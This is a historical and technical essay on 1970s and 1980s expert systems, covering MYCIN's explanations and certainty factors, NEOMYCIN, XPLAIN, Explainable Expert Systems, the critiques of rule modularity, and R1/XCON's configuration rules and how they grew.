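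A few rules depended more directly on the rest of the set. Rule 086 applied when nothing was yet known about whether the organism could live with oxygen and the culture was more than two days old. It then gave some evidence for two slow-growing types of organism. The interpreter held this rule back until all the ordinary rules on the subject had run, so its first condition was true only if none of them had reached a conclusion. An engineer who added another ordinary rule about oxygen could therefore stop Rule 086 from running in some cases without editing it.

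### NEOMYCIN

Davis had already added meta-rules to MYCIN to express strategy. These are rules about the order in which to use other rules. For a pelvic abscess, one meta-rule gives evidence of 0.4 that the program should try rules mentioning Enterobacteriaceae before rules mentioning gram-positive rods. Clancey objected that this meta-rule also omits its reason, which is that Enterobacteriaceae are a more common cause of pelvic infections. The general principle is to consider common causes first, but if every disease has its own meta-rule, the program applies that principle many times without stating it explicitly.

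NEOMYCIN, which was under way by the autumn of 1979, reorganised MYCIN's knowledge so that the principles could stand on their own. Its meta-rules do not name any disease or organism, and they reach the medical knowledge through labels such as "cause", "subtype" and "unusual causes". Clancey gives the example of a meta-rule that says to pursue any unusual causes. If the program currently suspects bacterial meningitis:

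1. The meta-rule looks up what the classification of diseases lists as unusual causes of bacterial meningitis.
2. It finds gram-negative rods, Enterobacteriaceae and *Listeria*, and adds them to the list of possibilities.
3. The program takes up each in turn. For gram-negative rods, a low count of white blood cells would be relevant evidence.
4. Before asking about the blood count, the program asks whether anything has weakened the patient's defences, since a physician would normally begin with this broader question.

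If a user asked why the program had turned to gram-negative rods, its own knowledge now contained the answer: they are an unusual cause, and it considers unusual causes after common ones. MYCIN could have answered only with the rule that needed the information. Digital's engineers later separated control rules from domain rules in XCON in a similar way.

NEOMYCIN's strategy was much easier to read, and its behavior easier to predict, because the order of inquiry followed from general meta-rules and a classification of diseases instead of from the arrangement of conditions in hundreds of medical rules. But the meta-rules were ordered too. Clancey marked some of this order as significant, such as taking common causes before unusual ones. Other parts were arbitrary because nobody had a theory of what the order should be, and a preference for comparing diseases at the same level before looking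 at their subtypes was still implicit in the order.

The people who wrote the original rules had to spend many hours with the NEOMYCIN team working out what their rules were for. Clancey warned that the new approach might require medical experts to classify their own knowledge, and that they would need considerable help. He later added that spelling out a strategy can make a program less robust. For example, NEOMYCIN had a meta-rule for asking general questions before specific ones. A more precise version might apply only when the doctor is in a hurry and the finding is rare. The program would then need information about how rare each finding is and whether the doctor is in a hurry, and it might fail to use the rule when it would have helped.

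Clancey's evidence for NEOMYCIN in the 1983 article is his analysis of MYCIN and examples of what the new meta-rules could do. He reports that the meta-rules were later used to interpret the sequence of questions an expert or a student asks about a patient. The same sequence could fit several interpretations, depending on what medical knowledge the program assumed the person had.

### XPLAIN

Clancey had to recover the reasons for a finished set of rules from the people who wrote them. William Swartout, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to build a program so that the reasons were never lost. He worked on the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which helped doctors set doses of the heart drug digitalis. The difference between a useful dose and a poisonous one is small and varies between patients. Gorry, whose 1973 paper had persuaded the MYCIN team to take explanation more seriously,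 helped build the Advisor.

In *A Digitalis Therapy Advisor with Explanations*, Swartout (1977) had already enabled the program to explain itself in English. To find out what else people would want to know, he held informal trials in spring 1979. Medical students and fellows ran the program and asked questions aloud, and he answered them himself. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) reports three kinds of question.

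Some questions were about method, such as how the program calculated the target amount of the drug in the body. The existing program could answer these by translating its code into English. Others asked for a justification. One person asked about the recommendations, "Why do we want to make a temporary reduction?" Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The program reduced the dose, but it did not contain that explanation. Other questions were about the meaning of the program's prompts. When prompted to say whether the patient's kidney function was stable, one user wanted to know whether this included function that was stable but abnormal.

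Swartout designed XPLAIN to justify a program's methods as well as describe them. He compares an ordinary expert system to a cook who can bake an excellent cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, he makes the related point that programmers need the justifying knowledge only while they are writing the program, so it does not appear in the finished code.

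XPLAIN therefore handed the writing to another program, an automatic programmer, and kept a record of the work. The automatic programmer drew on two stores of knowledge. The domain model held textbook facts, such as causes and classifications. The domain principles were methods for doing things, stated in general terms. For digitalis, the process went roughly as follows:

1. The automatic programmer starts with an abstract goal, which is to give the drug while anticipating toxic effects.
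2. A domain principle supplies a method: look for anything that makes the patient more sensitive to the drug, and reduce the dose if it is present.
3. The domain model supplies the particulars. Digitalis makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can be dangerous. A low level of potassium or a high level of calcium in the blood has the same effect.
4. The automatic programmer writes steps that check potassium and calcium and adjust the dose.
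5. It records which principle and which facts produced each step.

If a doctor asks why the program needs the calcium level, XPLAIN can trace its record back from step 4 to the danger to the heart. MYCIN could cite the rule that used a fact, but it had no record of how that rule came about.

A simpler way to add justifications would have been to store a sentence beside each rule. Swartout calls this canned text. It is easy to write, but it can go out of date when someone changes the rule, just as MYCIN's specialists could when someone changed the interpreter. In XPLAIN, the explanation and the code come from the same derivation. Chandrasekaran (1990), in *Explanation and the Theory of Expert Problem Solving*, describes another option, constructing an argument for a conclusion without referring to how the program reached it. He compares this to a mathematical proof, which can be convincing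 without retracing how the mathematician found it. Such an argument may be enough for a user who wants to know whether the advice is sound, but it would mislead an engineer trying to find out why the program went wrong.

XPLAIN's justifications show only that a step follows from the domain model and principles. If the model contains a false statement about calcium, the program will make the wrong adjustment and produce a fluent justification for it. The user can at least see the false statement and object to it.

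Separating facts from principles was also meant to make changes easier. Most of the principles for anticipating sensitivity to digitalis could serve for any drug, and Swartout reused much of the domain model to detect toxicity, a different task. This sharing saves work and keeps the parts of a program consistent. It also lets one edit to a fact change the program in several places. To find those places, an engineer has to run the automatic programmer or work out which principles will use the fact.

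This approach required a great deal of knowledge that the Advisor had not needed to give good advice, and an automatic programmer able to use it. Swartout rebuilt major portions of the Advisor this way and judged the resulting explanations superior. The 1979 trials tested the earlier program, so they are not evidence for that judgement. Swartout did not attempt a formal analysis of the trials, but used them to decide which questions to work on.

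### Explainable Expert Systems

Swartout moved to the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, where the Explainable Expert Systems project developed the idea further. The project aimed to improve explanations and make maintenance easier. Paris argues in its final report, *Explainable Expert Systems*, that these aims go together. An ordinary rule mixes facts about the subject, methods for solving problems and definitions of terms, which makes the rule hard both to explain and to change. The builder combined them mentally and left no record of the reasoning.

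The project's example was the Program Enhancement Advisor, a prototype that suggested improvements to Common Lisp programs. It suggested, for example, replacing `setq` with `setf`. Both store a value, but `setq` works only on simple variables, while `setf` also works on other kinds of storage location. A conventional expert system would have had a rule for replacing one with the other, and it could have justified the advice no better than MYCIN could justify its rule about tetracycline.

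The new system derived the suggestion from the goal of making a program easier to maintain. This goal matched a general plan for improving a characteristic of a program, which was to apply the transformations that improve that characteristic. When no plan matched a goal, the system used its domain model to restate the goal in equivalent terms. For example, it could divide the possible transformations into those it could find by looking at one expression and those that required looking at several parts of the program. The domain model also contained the facts about `setq` and `setf`, and it defined a transformation as improving maintainability if the new construct has a more general use than the old one. The system kept the whole derivation, so it could tell the user that it recommended `setf` because `setf` is more general than `setq`.

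Paris concedes in a footnote that some readers will disagree that this makes a program easier to maintain. She considers the justification especially important for them because it shows the reason for the recommendation. A programmer who disagrees with the definition of maintainability can also use the justification to tell which other suggestions to distrust, which would not be possible from the rule alone.

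The project also tried to let users ask follow-up questions. MYCIN produced explanations by filling in templates, so a user who did not understand one could get the same words again or the next rule in the chain. The new system planned each answer and recorded how it put the answer together, so it could clarify or elaborate.

In principle, maintenance would be easier because an engineer could change a fact or a general plan and let the system derive the specific actions. Paris calls capturing the complete reasoning behind a design "a daunting task", and the project captured only the parts that mattered most for explanation. The Program Enhancement Advisor shows that the method could work for a chosen set of transformations, but not how it would hold up over years of changes by many people, which is when maintenance becomes expensive.

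Clancey grew more doubtful about what such records could achieve. In MYCIN, the term "significance" gradually came to cover both evidence of infection and cultures free of contamination. The program still gave correct answers, but the rules that used the term became vaguer and harder to modify. In 1983 he thought a more principled representation could prevent this drift. Ten years later he had decided that it happens whenever people keep adding to a knowledge base. He had also stopped thinking of a justification as an objective statement of why a rule is true. He thought it more useful to record what had been wrong with the previous version, given how people had used it.

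### Did physicians need the reasons?

MYCIN's builders had a reasonable reply to much of this criticism. They had designed its explanations for physicians, who already knew a good deal of medicine and did not want a long explanation with every prescription. Wallis and Shortliffe say that the rules were designed largely for efficiency and so often left out causes that experts knew but a novice might need. For serious infections with *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, for example, MYCIN's first choices paired the drug carbenicillin with another antibiotic. The rule did not mention that the two drugs are more effective together, which a specialist would already have known. Clancey himself defends the rules in a postscript, saying that they worked well and that their uniform format let the team build and test MYCIN quickly at a time when little was known about building expert systems.

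The reply is weaker for MYCIN's intended users than for specialists. The program was meant to help doctors who were not experts on infections, and they might well not know why carbenicillin had to be given with a second drug. Clancey also recalls that the explanations were meant from the start to educate "naive users", so he was judging MYCIN by its builders' own aims. Swartout's trials add slight support, since participants with medical training still asked for justifications, but he does not say whether the questions came from students or from the more experienced fellows.

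Wallis and Shortliffe tried to serve both kinds of reader with a prototype that adjusted its explanations to the user. It stored causes as a chain in which each idea had one number for complexity and another for importance. When a user who reported an expertise of 3 out of 10 asked how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones, the program explained that the gland raises calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. At level 6, it added the breakdown of bone and the cells responsible. Someone had to assign the complexity and importance numbers by hand, and the program had no English interface.

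Medical knowledge was less help to people who had to change the rules. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* reports that people other than the original authors found MYCIN's rule set difficult to modify. Rule 500, for instance, is a table that converts the amount of protein in the spinal fluid into evidence for and against four types of meningitis, with a different set of certainty factors for each of five ranges. The expert's version was much simpler. If the protein level was below 40, he thought of a virus, and if it was above 100, he thought of bacteria, fungi or tuberculosis. As Clancey points out, a physician new to MYCIN would need to know why the table was correct before changing its numbers, but the program could only print the table.

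## MYCIN's certainty factors: rules that change each other's conclusions

MYCIN combined the certainty factors of all the rules that reached the same conclusion, so changing the certainty factor in Rule 500 could affect more than that rule. The right value for one rule therefore depended on which others might run. MYCIN had only a few hundred rules, but its builders were already arguing about such interactions in 1976.

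MYCIN's developers added numbers to its rules because their medical experts rarely spoke in absolutes. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of the 1984 book about the project, reports that the experts used phrases such as "lends credence to". Shortliffe and Buchanan first considered ordinary probabilities, then devised certainty factors, which represent how much evidence raises or lowers belief in a conclusion, not how probable the conclusion is. Some of the numbers also reflected how dangerous an organism was. A rule about burned patients gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. An encyclopedia article, *The Certainty-Factor Model*, calls the method the standard approach to uncertainty in rule-based systems.

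### How MYCIN combined the numbers

The arithmetic was short. The premise is the IF part of a rule.

- The certainty of a conclusion was the certainty of the premise multiplied by the rule's certainty factor. If the premise had several conditions joined by AND, MYCIN used the lowest of their certainties.
- If two rules supported the same conclusion with values a and b, the result was a + b(1 − a).
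- If one rule supported a conclusion and another opposed it, MYCIN added the positive and negative values, then divided by 1 minus the smaller of the two, ignoring signs.
- A premise counted as true only if its certainty was above 0.2.

Under the second formula, each new piece of evidence removes a share of the remaining doubt. A certainty factor of 0.6 leaves 0.4 of doubt. A second rule at 0.5 removes half of that and raises the certainty factor to 0.8.

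Suppose that an expert has written the first of these rules and now adds the second:

- IF A, THEN H (0.6)
- IF A and B, THEN H (0.7)

The expert means that A and B together justify a certainty of 0.7. But whenever the second rule runs, the first runs too, so MYCIN counts A twice and computes 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.88. To get 0.7, the expert would have to give the second rule a certainty factor of 0.25. Someone reading that rule alone would then think that A and B together were weak evidence, and if anyone later deleted the first rule, MYCIN would compute only 0.25 for patients with both findings.

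The threshold of 0.2 caused a different kind of interaction. Consider a chain of three rules:

- IF A, THEN X (0.3)
- IF X, THEN Y (0.9)
- IF Y, THEN Z (0.8)

If A is certain, X gets 0.3, Y gets 0.27 and Z gets about 0.22. If an engineer lowers the first rule's certainty factor from 0.3 to 0.2, X is no longer above the threshold, so the second rule fails, and Y and Z disappear along with every conclusion that depends on them. Without the threshold, Y and Z would only fall to 0.18 and 0.14. If someone later adds a rule that gives X another 0.1, X rises to 0.28 and the whole chain returns.

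The team had added the threshold mainly to keep MYCIN from asking a string of questions based on very weak evidence. A user could still ask why MYCIN had not concluded Y and learn which condition had failed. But the wording of the rule that failed had not changed, and the engineer who edited the first rule had no reason to look at it.

Even splitting one rule into several could change the result. MYCIN did not accept rules whose main connective was OR, so an expert who wanted "IF A or B or C, THEN D" normally wrote three rules. Carli Scott pointed out that the three alternatives could also go inside a single condition. The two versions are logically equivalent, but if all three findings are certain and each rule has a certainty factor of 0.5, the single rule gives D a certainty of 0.5, while the three separate rules together give it 0.875. The team doubted that the difference would matter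 much in practice.

They were more concerned about conflicting evidence. Until about 1977, MYCIN subtracted the total evidence against a conclusion from the total evidence for it. Eight or nine favourable rules could bring a conclusion to 0.999, and a single opposing rule at 0.8 would then cut it to 0.199, just below the threshold. Bill van Melle replaced subtraction with the third formula above, which gives 0.995. This corrected some faulty inferences without anyone editing a medical rule, but the same rules could now produce different advice.

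### The dispute over small numbers

In early 1976 Victor Yu, who later led the blind test of MYCIN's advice, was writing the rules for meningitis. Doctors often decide to treat for an organism after collecting many small clues, so he gave some rules certainty factors of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.15. None of these rules could get a conclusion past the threshold alone, but several together could.

Clancey objected in an email to the group. He doubted that anyone could give a finding a weight "that is independent of the entire context". Two findings weighted 0.1 each might be convincing together, while another pair with the same weights might make no sense in the same patient. Yu answered that his findings were independent and that keeping them in separate rules covered subtle cases he would otherwise miss. According to Scott, Yu assigned the numbers from a consistent scale and did not adjust them when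 he disliked the program's answer.

Another member of the group, Jan Aikins, asked whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without harming Yu's system. Yu thought his guidelines would make this easier than adding to the older set of about 200 rules for blood infections. With the older set, he thought it likely that a new rule by someone outside the project "could cause the system to malfunction".

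Clancey then wrote a memo with an example about whether to carry an umbrella. In its three rules, a forecast of a 20% chance of rain supports rain at 0.1, many clouds support it at 0.1, and summer counts against it at -0.9. Given all three facts, the formula then in use produced -0.71, but Clancey's own judgement was 0.5, because clouds and a forecast of rain meant much more to him in summer, when he expected neither. Van Melle's later formula would have done worse, at about -0.88.

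Clancey's remedy was to write rules for the combinations that mattered, such as a cloudy summer day with rain in the forecast. This works for three facts, but ten facts have 1,013 combinations of two or more. He admitted that he had long assumed "because a rule looks like a discrete object it is necessarily modular". He also found that Shortliffe had already written in his dissertation that dependent pieces of evidence belonged in a single rule, and that someone should screen new rules for improper interactions with old ones. Clancey suspected that most of his colleagues had also missed the importance of this advice.

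### What the formulas assume

Adams (1976), an outside critic, reached similar conclusions in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*. He showed that much of MYCIN's arithmetic follows from ordinary probability theory if the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that the presence of one doesn't change the chance of another. In the version he examined, they had to be independent both among all patients and among those with the disease.

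The assumption limits which certainty factors can be combined. Suppose that 1 patient in 11 has a disease and that one finding supports it at 0.7. By the original definition of certainty factors, the finding removes 70% of the doubt, which raises the probability eightfold, from 1/11 to 8/11. If a second finding is independent in Adams's sense, it multiplies the probability again, but by at most 11/8, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Its certainty factor must therefore be below 0.04. An expert who gave the second rule a modest 0.3 would contradict the assumptions behind the formula, even though neither rule mentions the other.

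Adams also showed that certainty factors could rank diagnoses in the wrong order. If evidence raises the probability of one disease from 0.8 to 0.9, its certainty factor is 0.5. If the same evidence raises the probability of a second disease from 0.2 to 0.8, its certainty factor is 0.75, although the second disease is still less likely. He thought MYCIN avoided serious problems because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple, and that the method would not work as well in many other fields.

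David Heckerman, then at Stanford, found that the original definition of certainty factors was inconsistent with MYCIN's formulas. In *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985), he starts with a hypothesis that has a probability of 0.4 and applies two findings, with certainty factors of 0.7 and -0.5. Under the definition, the final probability is 0.41 if the favourable finding comes first and 0.76 if it comes second. MYCIN's builders wanted the order of evidence to make no difference, and their formula for combining rules met that requirement.

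Heckerman therefore kept the properties the builders wanted and looked for probabilistic quantities that had them. The suitable quantities all depend on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A rule can keep the same certainty factor whatever else is known only if the pieces of evidence are independent of one another both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Shortliffe had already discussed this requirement in an internal memo in January 1976. INTERNIST-1, another medical program, implicitly relied on the same assumption, according to Horvitz and Heckerman's *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence Research*.

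### The myth of modularity

Heckerman and Horvitz (1986), in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, used this result to dispute the claim that a person can change one rule without checking the others. They argued that "modularity" covered two properties. Syntactic modularity means that an engineer can add or delete a rule without rewriting the rest, and the program will still run. Semantic modularity means that the remaining rules are still correct after the change. MYCIN was syntactically modular, and the myth was that this made it semantically modular too.

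A rule is semantically modular if its certainty factor is the same whatever information the program already has: CF(H, E, e) = CF(H, E, ∅). Here H is the hypothesis, E is the new evidence, e is the information the program already has, and ∅ means it has none.

One of their examples shows how easily this fails. A person holds one of three urns, each equally likely, and draws balls from it, putting each ball back before the next draw. The first urn contains equal numbers of white and black balls, the second only white, and the third only black.

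1. A black ball rules out the all-white urn but makes the all-black one more likely. The probability of the mixed urn stays at one third, so the certainty factor for "IF black, THEN mixed urn" is 0.
2. By the same reasoning, the certainty factor for "IF white, THEN mixed urn" is also 0.
3. If the person draws one ball of each colour, the urn must be the mixed one, and the certainty should be 1. MYCIN's formula combines 0 and 0 to give 0.

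Each rule is exactly right when used alone. The draws from any particular urn are independent, but "not the mixed urn" covers two very different urns, and the first ball rules out one of them. The same difficulty arises whenever there are more than two competing hypotheses and several pieces of evidence, as in MYCIN, which chose among 120 organisms.

Evidence that bears on two hypotheses causes a similar problem. In an example Heckerman and Horvitz take from Kim and Pearl, a neighbour phones Mr. Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. Holmes suspects a burglar until the radio reports an earthquake, which could also have set off the alarm. The rules "IF alarm, THEN burglary" and "IF alarm, THEN earthquake" cannot have fixed certainty factors, because how strongly the alarm supports either conclusion depends on what Holmes knows about the other cause. Some of MYCIN's rules also drew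 several conclusions from one finding, particularly tables such as Rule 500.

Heckerman and Horvitz made an exception for rules that involve no uncertainty. A rule that parallel lines do not intersect remains true whatever other rules an engineer adds. This is correct for logic, where nothing withdraws an established conclusion, but not for a program whose rules overwrite facts, as Rule 4 did in the parcel office.

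Their alternative was the influence diagram, which has arrows between related facts and a table of probabilities for each fact. The table for the alarm gives its probability for every combination of burglary and earthquake. If Holmes remembers that it is April Fools' Day and that his neighbour may be playing a prank, the engineer adds an arrow to "phone call" and revises only that table. The facts still interact, but the engineer can see from the arrows which numbers to reconsider. The drawback is that each additional yes-or-no cause doubles the size of a table.

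### Did the exact numbers matter?

These criticisms prove that certainty factors could not usually be exact, but they do not show how large the errors were in real cases. The MYCIN team had reason to think the errors were small, since the program gave good advice. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much its advice depended on the values of the certainty factors.

They used the ten meningitis cases from the blind test and rounded the certainty factors in all the rules to progressively coarser scales. MYCIN's original scale had 1,000 steps between 0 and 1. With five steps, for example, every positive certainty factor became 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. With two, it became 0, 0.5 or 1. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reports these results:

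| Steps between 0 and 1 | Cases with a different list of organisms (of 10) | Cases with a different treatment (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

Treatment changed little. On the coarsest scale, a rule at 0.2 became worthless and a rule at 0.8 became certain, yet seven of the ten patients would still have received the same drugs. This is good evidence against the worry that MYCIN worked only because someone had carefully tuned its numbers. Yu had insisted in 1976 that the meningitis rules were sensitive to certainty factors, but the experiment suggests he was largely wrong about treatment.

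The diagnoses were less stable than the treatments. The team explained that one drug often covers many organisms, so the diagnosis could change without changing the prescription. *Sensitivity Analysis*, a page of lecture notes, adds that MYCIN treated every organism with a certainty factor above 0.2 as a precaution. A program that had to name a single cause would not have had this protection against unstable diagnoses.

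The team also pointed out that MYCIN's chains of rules were short and that a single rule often settled a conclusion, so there were few certainty factors to combine. Both are reasons to expect little rule interaction in MYCIN, but neither would necessarily hold in a larger system, which could have longer chains or more rules for each conclusion. Clancey and Cooper also rounded all the certainty factors at once, which mostly kept stronger rules ahead of weaker ones. They did not add or remove rules, which is what the modularity claim concerns.

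In *Sociopathic Knowledge Bases*, Wilkins and Ma (1989) describe an experiment in removing rules. They ran about 370 diagnostic rules, which they had corrected and extended with the help of a learning program, on 112 solved cases from MYCIN's library. The rules diagnosed 73 cases correctly. Deleting 21 rules raised the total to 80, although each deleted rule had met the researchers' standard for a good rule. Correct diagnoses of primary brain tumours rose from 3 to 10 out of 16, but those of bacterial meningitis fell from 14 to 12 out of 16. Wilkins and Ma called the experiment preliminary. They chose the deletions using the same 112 cases on which they measured the improvement, so the gain might be smaller on new patients.

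They also explain why correcting one rule at a time may not help. One of their rules said that surgery and a gram-negative infection supported *Klebsiella* with a certainty factor of 0.77, and it was wrong for 8 of the 81 patients who did not have that organism. Narrowing "surgery" to "neurosurgery" reduced the errors to 2 and raised the certainty factor to 0.92. The new rule is more accurate, but when it is wrong, its higher certainty factor makes it harder for other rules to outweigh.

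Wilkins and Ma proved that finding the best subset of such rules is NP-hard, so no known method is both fast and certain to succeed on every rule set. Trying every subset is impractical, since 370 rules have more than 10^111 subsets. Their program removed a few suspect rules at a time and reran all the cases after each round.

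## R1, 1978 to 1981: growth by adding rules

R1 built a single arrangement of computer parts one step at a time, and a rule could alter what later rules did by changing the unfinished arrangement they worked on. MYCIN's rules, by contrast, affected one another largely through the numbers attached to their conclusions, which R1's rules did not have.

### The configuration task

Digital let customers choose from many options when ordering a computer, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Before technicians could assemble one, somebody had to check that the order was complete and work out where every part went. John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote R1 to do this for one model, the VAX-11/780. The program took a customer's order, typically for about 90 parts, added anything that was missing, and produced diagrams for the technicians.

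In *R1*, McDermott (1980) estimates that configuring this model required more than 3,300 facts, about eight for each of 420 parts, as well as rules for combining the parts. Some of these rules were intricate. For example, circuit boards plugged into the slots of a backplane, and backplanes fitted into a box with room for five four-slot backplanes. A nine-slot backplane could usually replace two of these, but not the second and third. The box had two power regulators, one for the first two positions and one for the rest, and all the boards in a backplane had to draw power from the same regulator.

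Digital had already tried and failed several times to write a configuration program. In *The Formative Years* (1981), McDermott attributes these failures to the amount of knowledge involved, which he thought traditional programming tools handled badly. A typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each. The experts also remembered much of what they knew only when they saw a program make a mistake, so the program had to be easy to correct repeatedly. This explanation is plausible, but McDermott gives no details of the earlier programs, and he was comparing them with his own.

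The project began after Sam Fuller left Carnegie Mellon for Digital and put the two organisations in touch in 1978. Digital would not pay for the work until it had seen a prototype. McDermott and his colleague Mike Rychener nearly started with another family of computers, the PDP-11, which had more than ten times as many parts and vaguer constraints. McDermott believed that if they had, Digital would probably never have adopted R1.

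### One rule, PUT-UB-MODULE-6

One of R1's published rules deals with multiplexers, which connect several terminals to the computer. A multiplexer's boards go into a backplane on the unibus, a channel between the computer and its peripheral devices. The terminals connect through a panel, which must be in the same cabinet as the boards. In slightly simplified English, the rule applies if:

1. the current subtask is putting unibus modules into the backplanes of a box
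2. R1 has chosen which module to try next
3. that module is a multiplexer
4. R1 has not yet given it any panel space
5. the type and number of slots it needs are known
6. a suitable backplane has that many slots free
7. the unibus load on that backplane is known
8. the position of the backplane in the box is known

The rule starts another subtask, which checks the panel space for a multiplexer, but it does not place the multiplexer. In a published run on an order of 142 parts, R1 started placing a module on cycle 667 and turned to panel space for a multiplexer on cycle 668. If the cabinet has no panel space left, other rules determine what R1 does next, which may be to try a different module.

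R1's first version was written in OPS4, a general-purpose language for rule-based programs. McDermott admits that a rule in OPS4 "looks only remotely like its English equivalent", so someone who knew the hardware but not OPS4 needed a person to translate PUT-UB-MODULE-6 before they could check it against a manual. MYCIN could print its own rules in English, whereas Digital's experts looked at R1's diagrams and discussed any faulty rules with McDermott.

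### How R1 chose its next step

R1 divided the work into subtasks, which McDermott called contexts. In April 1980 it had 84 contexts with about eight rules each, not counting those for printing the results. They fell under six main stages, which McDermott based largely on how Digital's experts approached the job.

| Stage | Rules |
|---|---|
| Check the order for serious problems and missing parts | 196 |
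| Fill the cabinets for the central processor | 87 |
| Put boxes into the expansion cabinets and modules into the boxes | 256 |
| Assign panels | 30 |
| Lay the system out on the floor | 61 |
| Choose the cables | 36 |

Another 106 rules printed the results, for a total of 772. When R1 started a subtask, it added a marker with the subtask's name to working memory. Each rule had conditions that tested for its subtask's marker, so only rules for the current subtask could run.

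Several of these rules were often satisfied at once. In many cases the choice between them made no difference, as when two identical disk drives were waiting and either could go first. When it did matter, R1 relied heavily on a form of conflict resolution called the special-case strategy. If one satisfied rule matches all the facts that another matches, plus at least one more, the interpreter runs the more specific rule, on the assumption that it was written for the particular situation.

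Two rules for power supplies show how much depended on this strategy. ASSIGN-POWER-SUPPLY-2 covers a module of any type that R1 has put in a cabinet. If there is room for a power supply and one is available, the rule installs it. ASSIGN-POWER-SUPPLY-7 covers only unibus adaptors, which also need a particular regulator. If the regulator is available, this rule installs both the power supply and the regulator.

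1. R1 has put a unibus adaptor in the cabinet, and a power supply and a regulator are available. Both rules are satisfied.
2. Rule 7 matches everything that Rule 2 matches, and the regulator as well, so the interpreter runs Rule 7.
3. The power supply is now in place. Rule 2 no longer has an empty space to fill for that adaptor, so it does not run.

If the order did not include the regulator, another rule added one. Rule 2 is wrong on its own, because it requires only a power supply for a module of any type. It gives the right result because the interpreter selects Rule 7 over it when both apply. If an engineer deleted Rule 7, Rule 2 would install power supplies for unibus adaptors without their regulators, even though its own wording had not changed.

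R1 used the same strategy to decide when to leave a subtask. Each subtask had a rule that checked only that the subtask was current, and then ended it. Every other rule in the subtask was a special case of this rule, so this rule ran only when no other could. McDermott later called all 84 of these rules "embarrassingly enough, completely unnecessary", having realised that one general rule could replace them.

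R1 rarely had to undo a step. Its method, which McDermott called Match, worked under two conditions. At each step, R1 had to have enough information to tell whether an action was acceptable, and that action could affect only decisions R1 had not yet made. The order of the subtasks was therefore essential. For example, R1 had to assign boxes to cabinets before placing modules because it needed to know the length of the unibus.

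The exception was fitting modules into boxes. The modules had a best sequence on the unibus, but following it could take more space than the boxes had. R1 tried the best sequence, then a slightly worse one, then any sequence that saved space, and finally added another box. It skipped any attempt that its estimates of space had already ruled out. In 20 sample runs, it needed more than one attempt on only two customer orders.

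Grouping rules by subtask made R1 easier to follow than a single pool of 772 rules would have been. In *R1*, a short conference paper with the same main title as the longer report, McDermott (1980) calls each rule "a more or less autonomous piece of knowledge". Yet he could not calculate exactly how many different rules might run immediately after a given rule, because that would have meant tracing the effects of every possible order, which he calls "more or less impossible" in the longer report. The subtasks let him put an upper limit of about eight on the average. He observed an average of about two in the 20 sample runs and guessed that the true figure was three, which the conference paper gives as if it were a measurement.

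### From 250 rules to 850

McDermott wrote the prototype after a few days of instruction at Digital and repeated readings of two configuration manuals. He demonstrated it in April 1979 to about 60 people, who received it with "guarded enthusiasm". It could configure simple orders, and he guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. He suggested that an adequate version might take four or five months, and this became a commitment to deliver a version by the end of September that could configure 75% of orders correctly. McDermott met the deadline with a day and a half to spare, but by then the number of rules had tripled.

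| Date | Approximate number of rules | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Exceptions and further types of part |
| June 1980 | 500 | Rewrite in OPS5 |
| December 1980 | 850 | New capabilities and missing knowledge |

R1's growth in 1979 came mostly from exceptions. Experts described their work in the form "do this, unless", and found it hard to list the exceptions on request. When McDermott pressed them for anything he had missed, they usually assured him there was nothing. Then they saw R1's output and asked how it could have done that. The missing conditions generally seemed obvious once explained.

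He corrected most mistakes by what he called rule splitting. The subtask in which R1 had gone wrong was usually clear, so he could find the faulty rule quickly. He asked the expert what R1 should have done and what would have indicated this, then copied the rule and added the missing condition to the copy. When the exception arose, the special-case strategy made the interpreter apply the copy instead of the original. More often than not, R1 did not yet have the information the new condition tested for, so he also had to add rules to gather it. One mistake often reminded the expert of several related exceptions, so a single conversation could produce several rules.

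In the first half of 1980, McDermott and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon rewrote R1 in OPS5, a newer version of the language with more intelligible rules. They could have translated the old rules in a few weeks, but they chose to reorganise them as well, which took about four months of one person's work in total. The new version could do more with a third fewer rules:

- They removed about 100 rules that tested whether R1 had finished a subtask.
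- They removed about 50 that looked up extra information on parts, because OPS5 let a rule match only the relevant items in a longer description.
- They removed about 150 by cutting duplication, replacing groups of specific rules with general ones, and simplifying the way R1 did things.
- They added about 25 for new capabilities and another 25 to replace two pieces of LISP code.

McDermott had written two subtasks as fixed LISP procedures because the experts had sworn that they had told him everything about those subtasks, but the experts turned out to be wrong.

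R1 then grew by about 350 rules in six months. About 100 supplied knowledge that users had found missing, and the rest gave R1 three new abilities. About 50 rules let it configure an incomplete order in two ways, about 100 let it follow a customer's special requirements, and about 100 let it arrange equipment in a real room. The earlier version had placed everything in a line, as if the room were indefinitely long. The new floor-layout rules sometimes undid their own work. If a group of parts did not fit in the remaining space, R1 removed the previous group and tried it somewhere else.

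### A successful test and eight months of complaints

Digital tested R1 in October and November 1979 to decide whether it could replace human experts. Six experts checked its output for the 50 most recent orders. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest. They checked the orders in batches of ten. After each batch, McDermott corrected the faulty rules and an engineer at Digital corrected the descriptions of parts. R1 then redid the orders it had configured incorrectly, along with the next batch.

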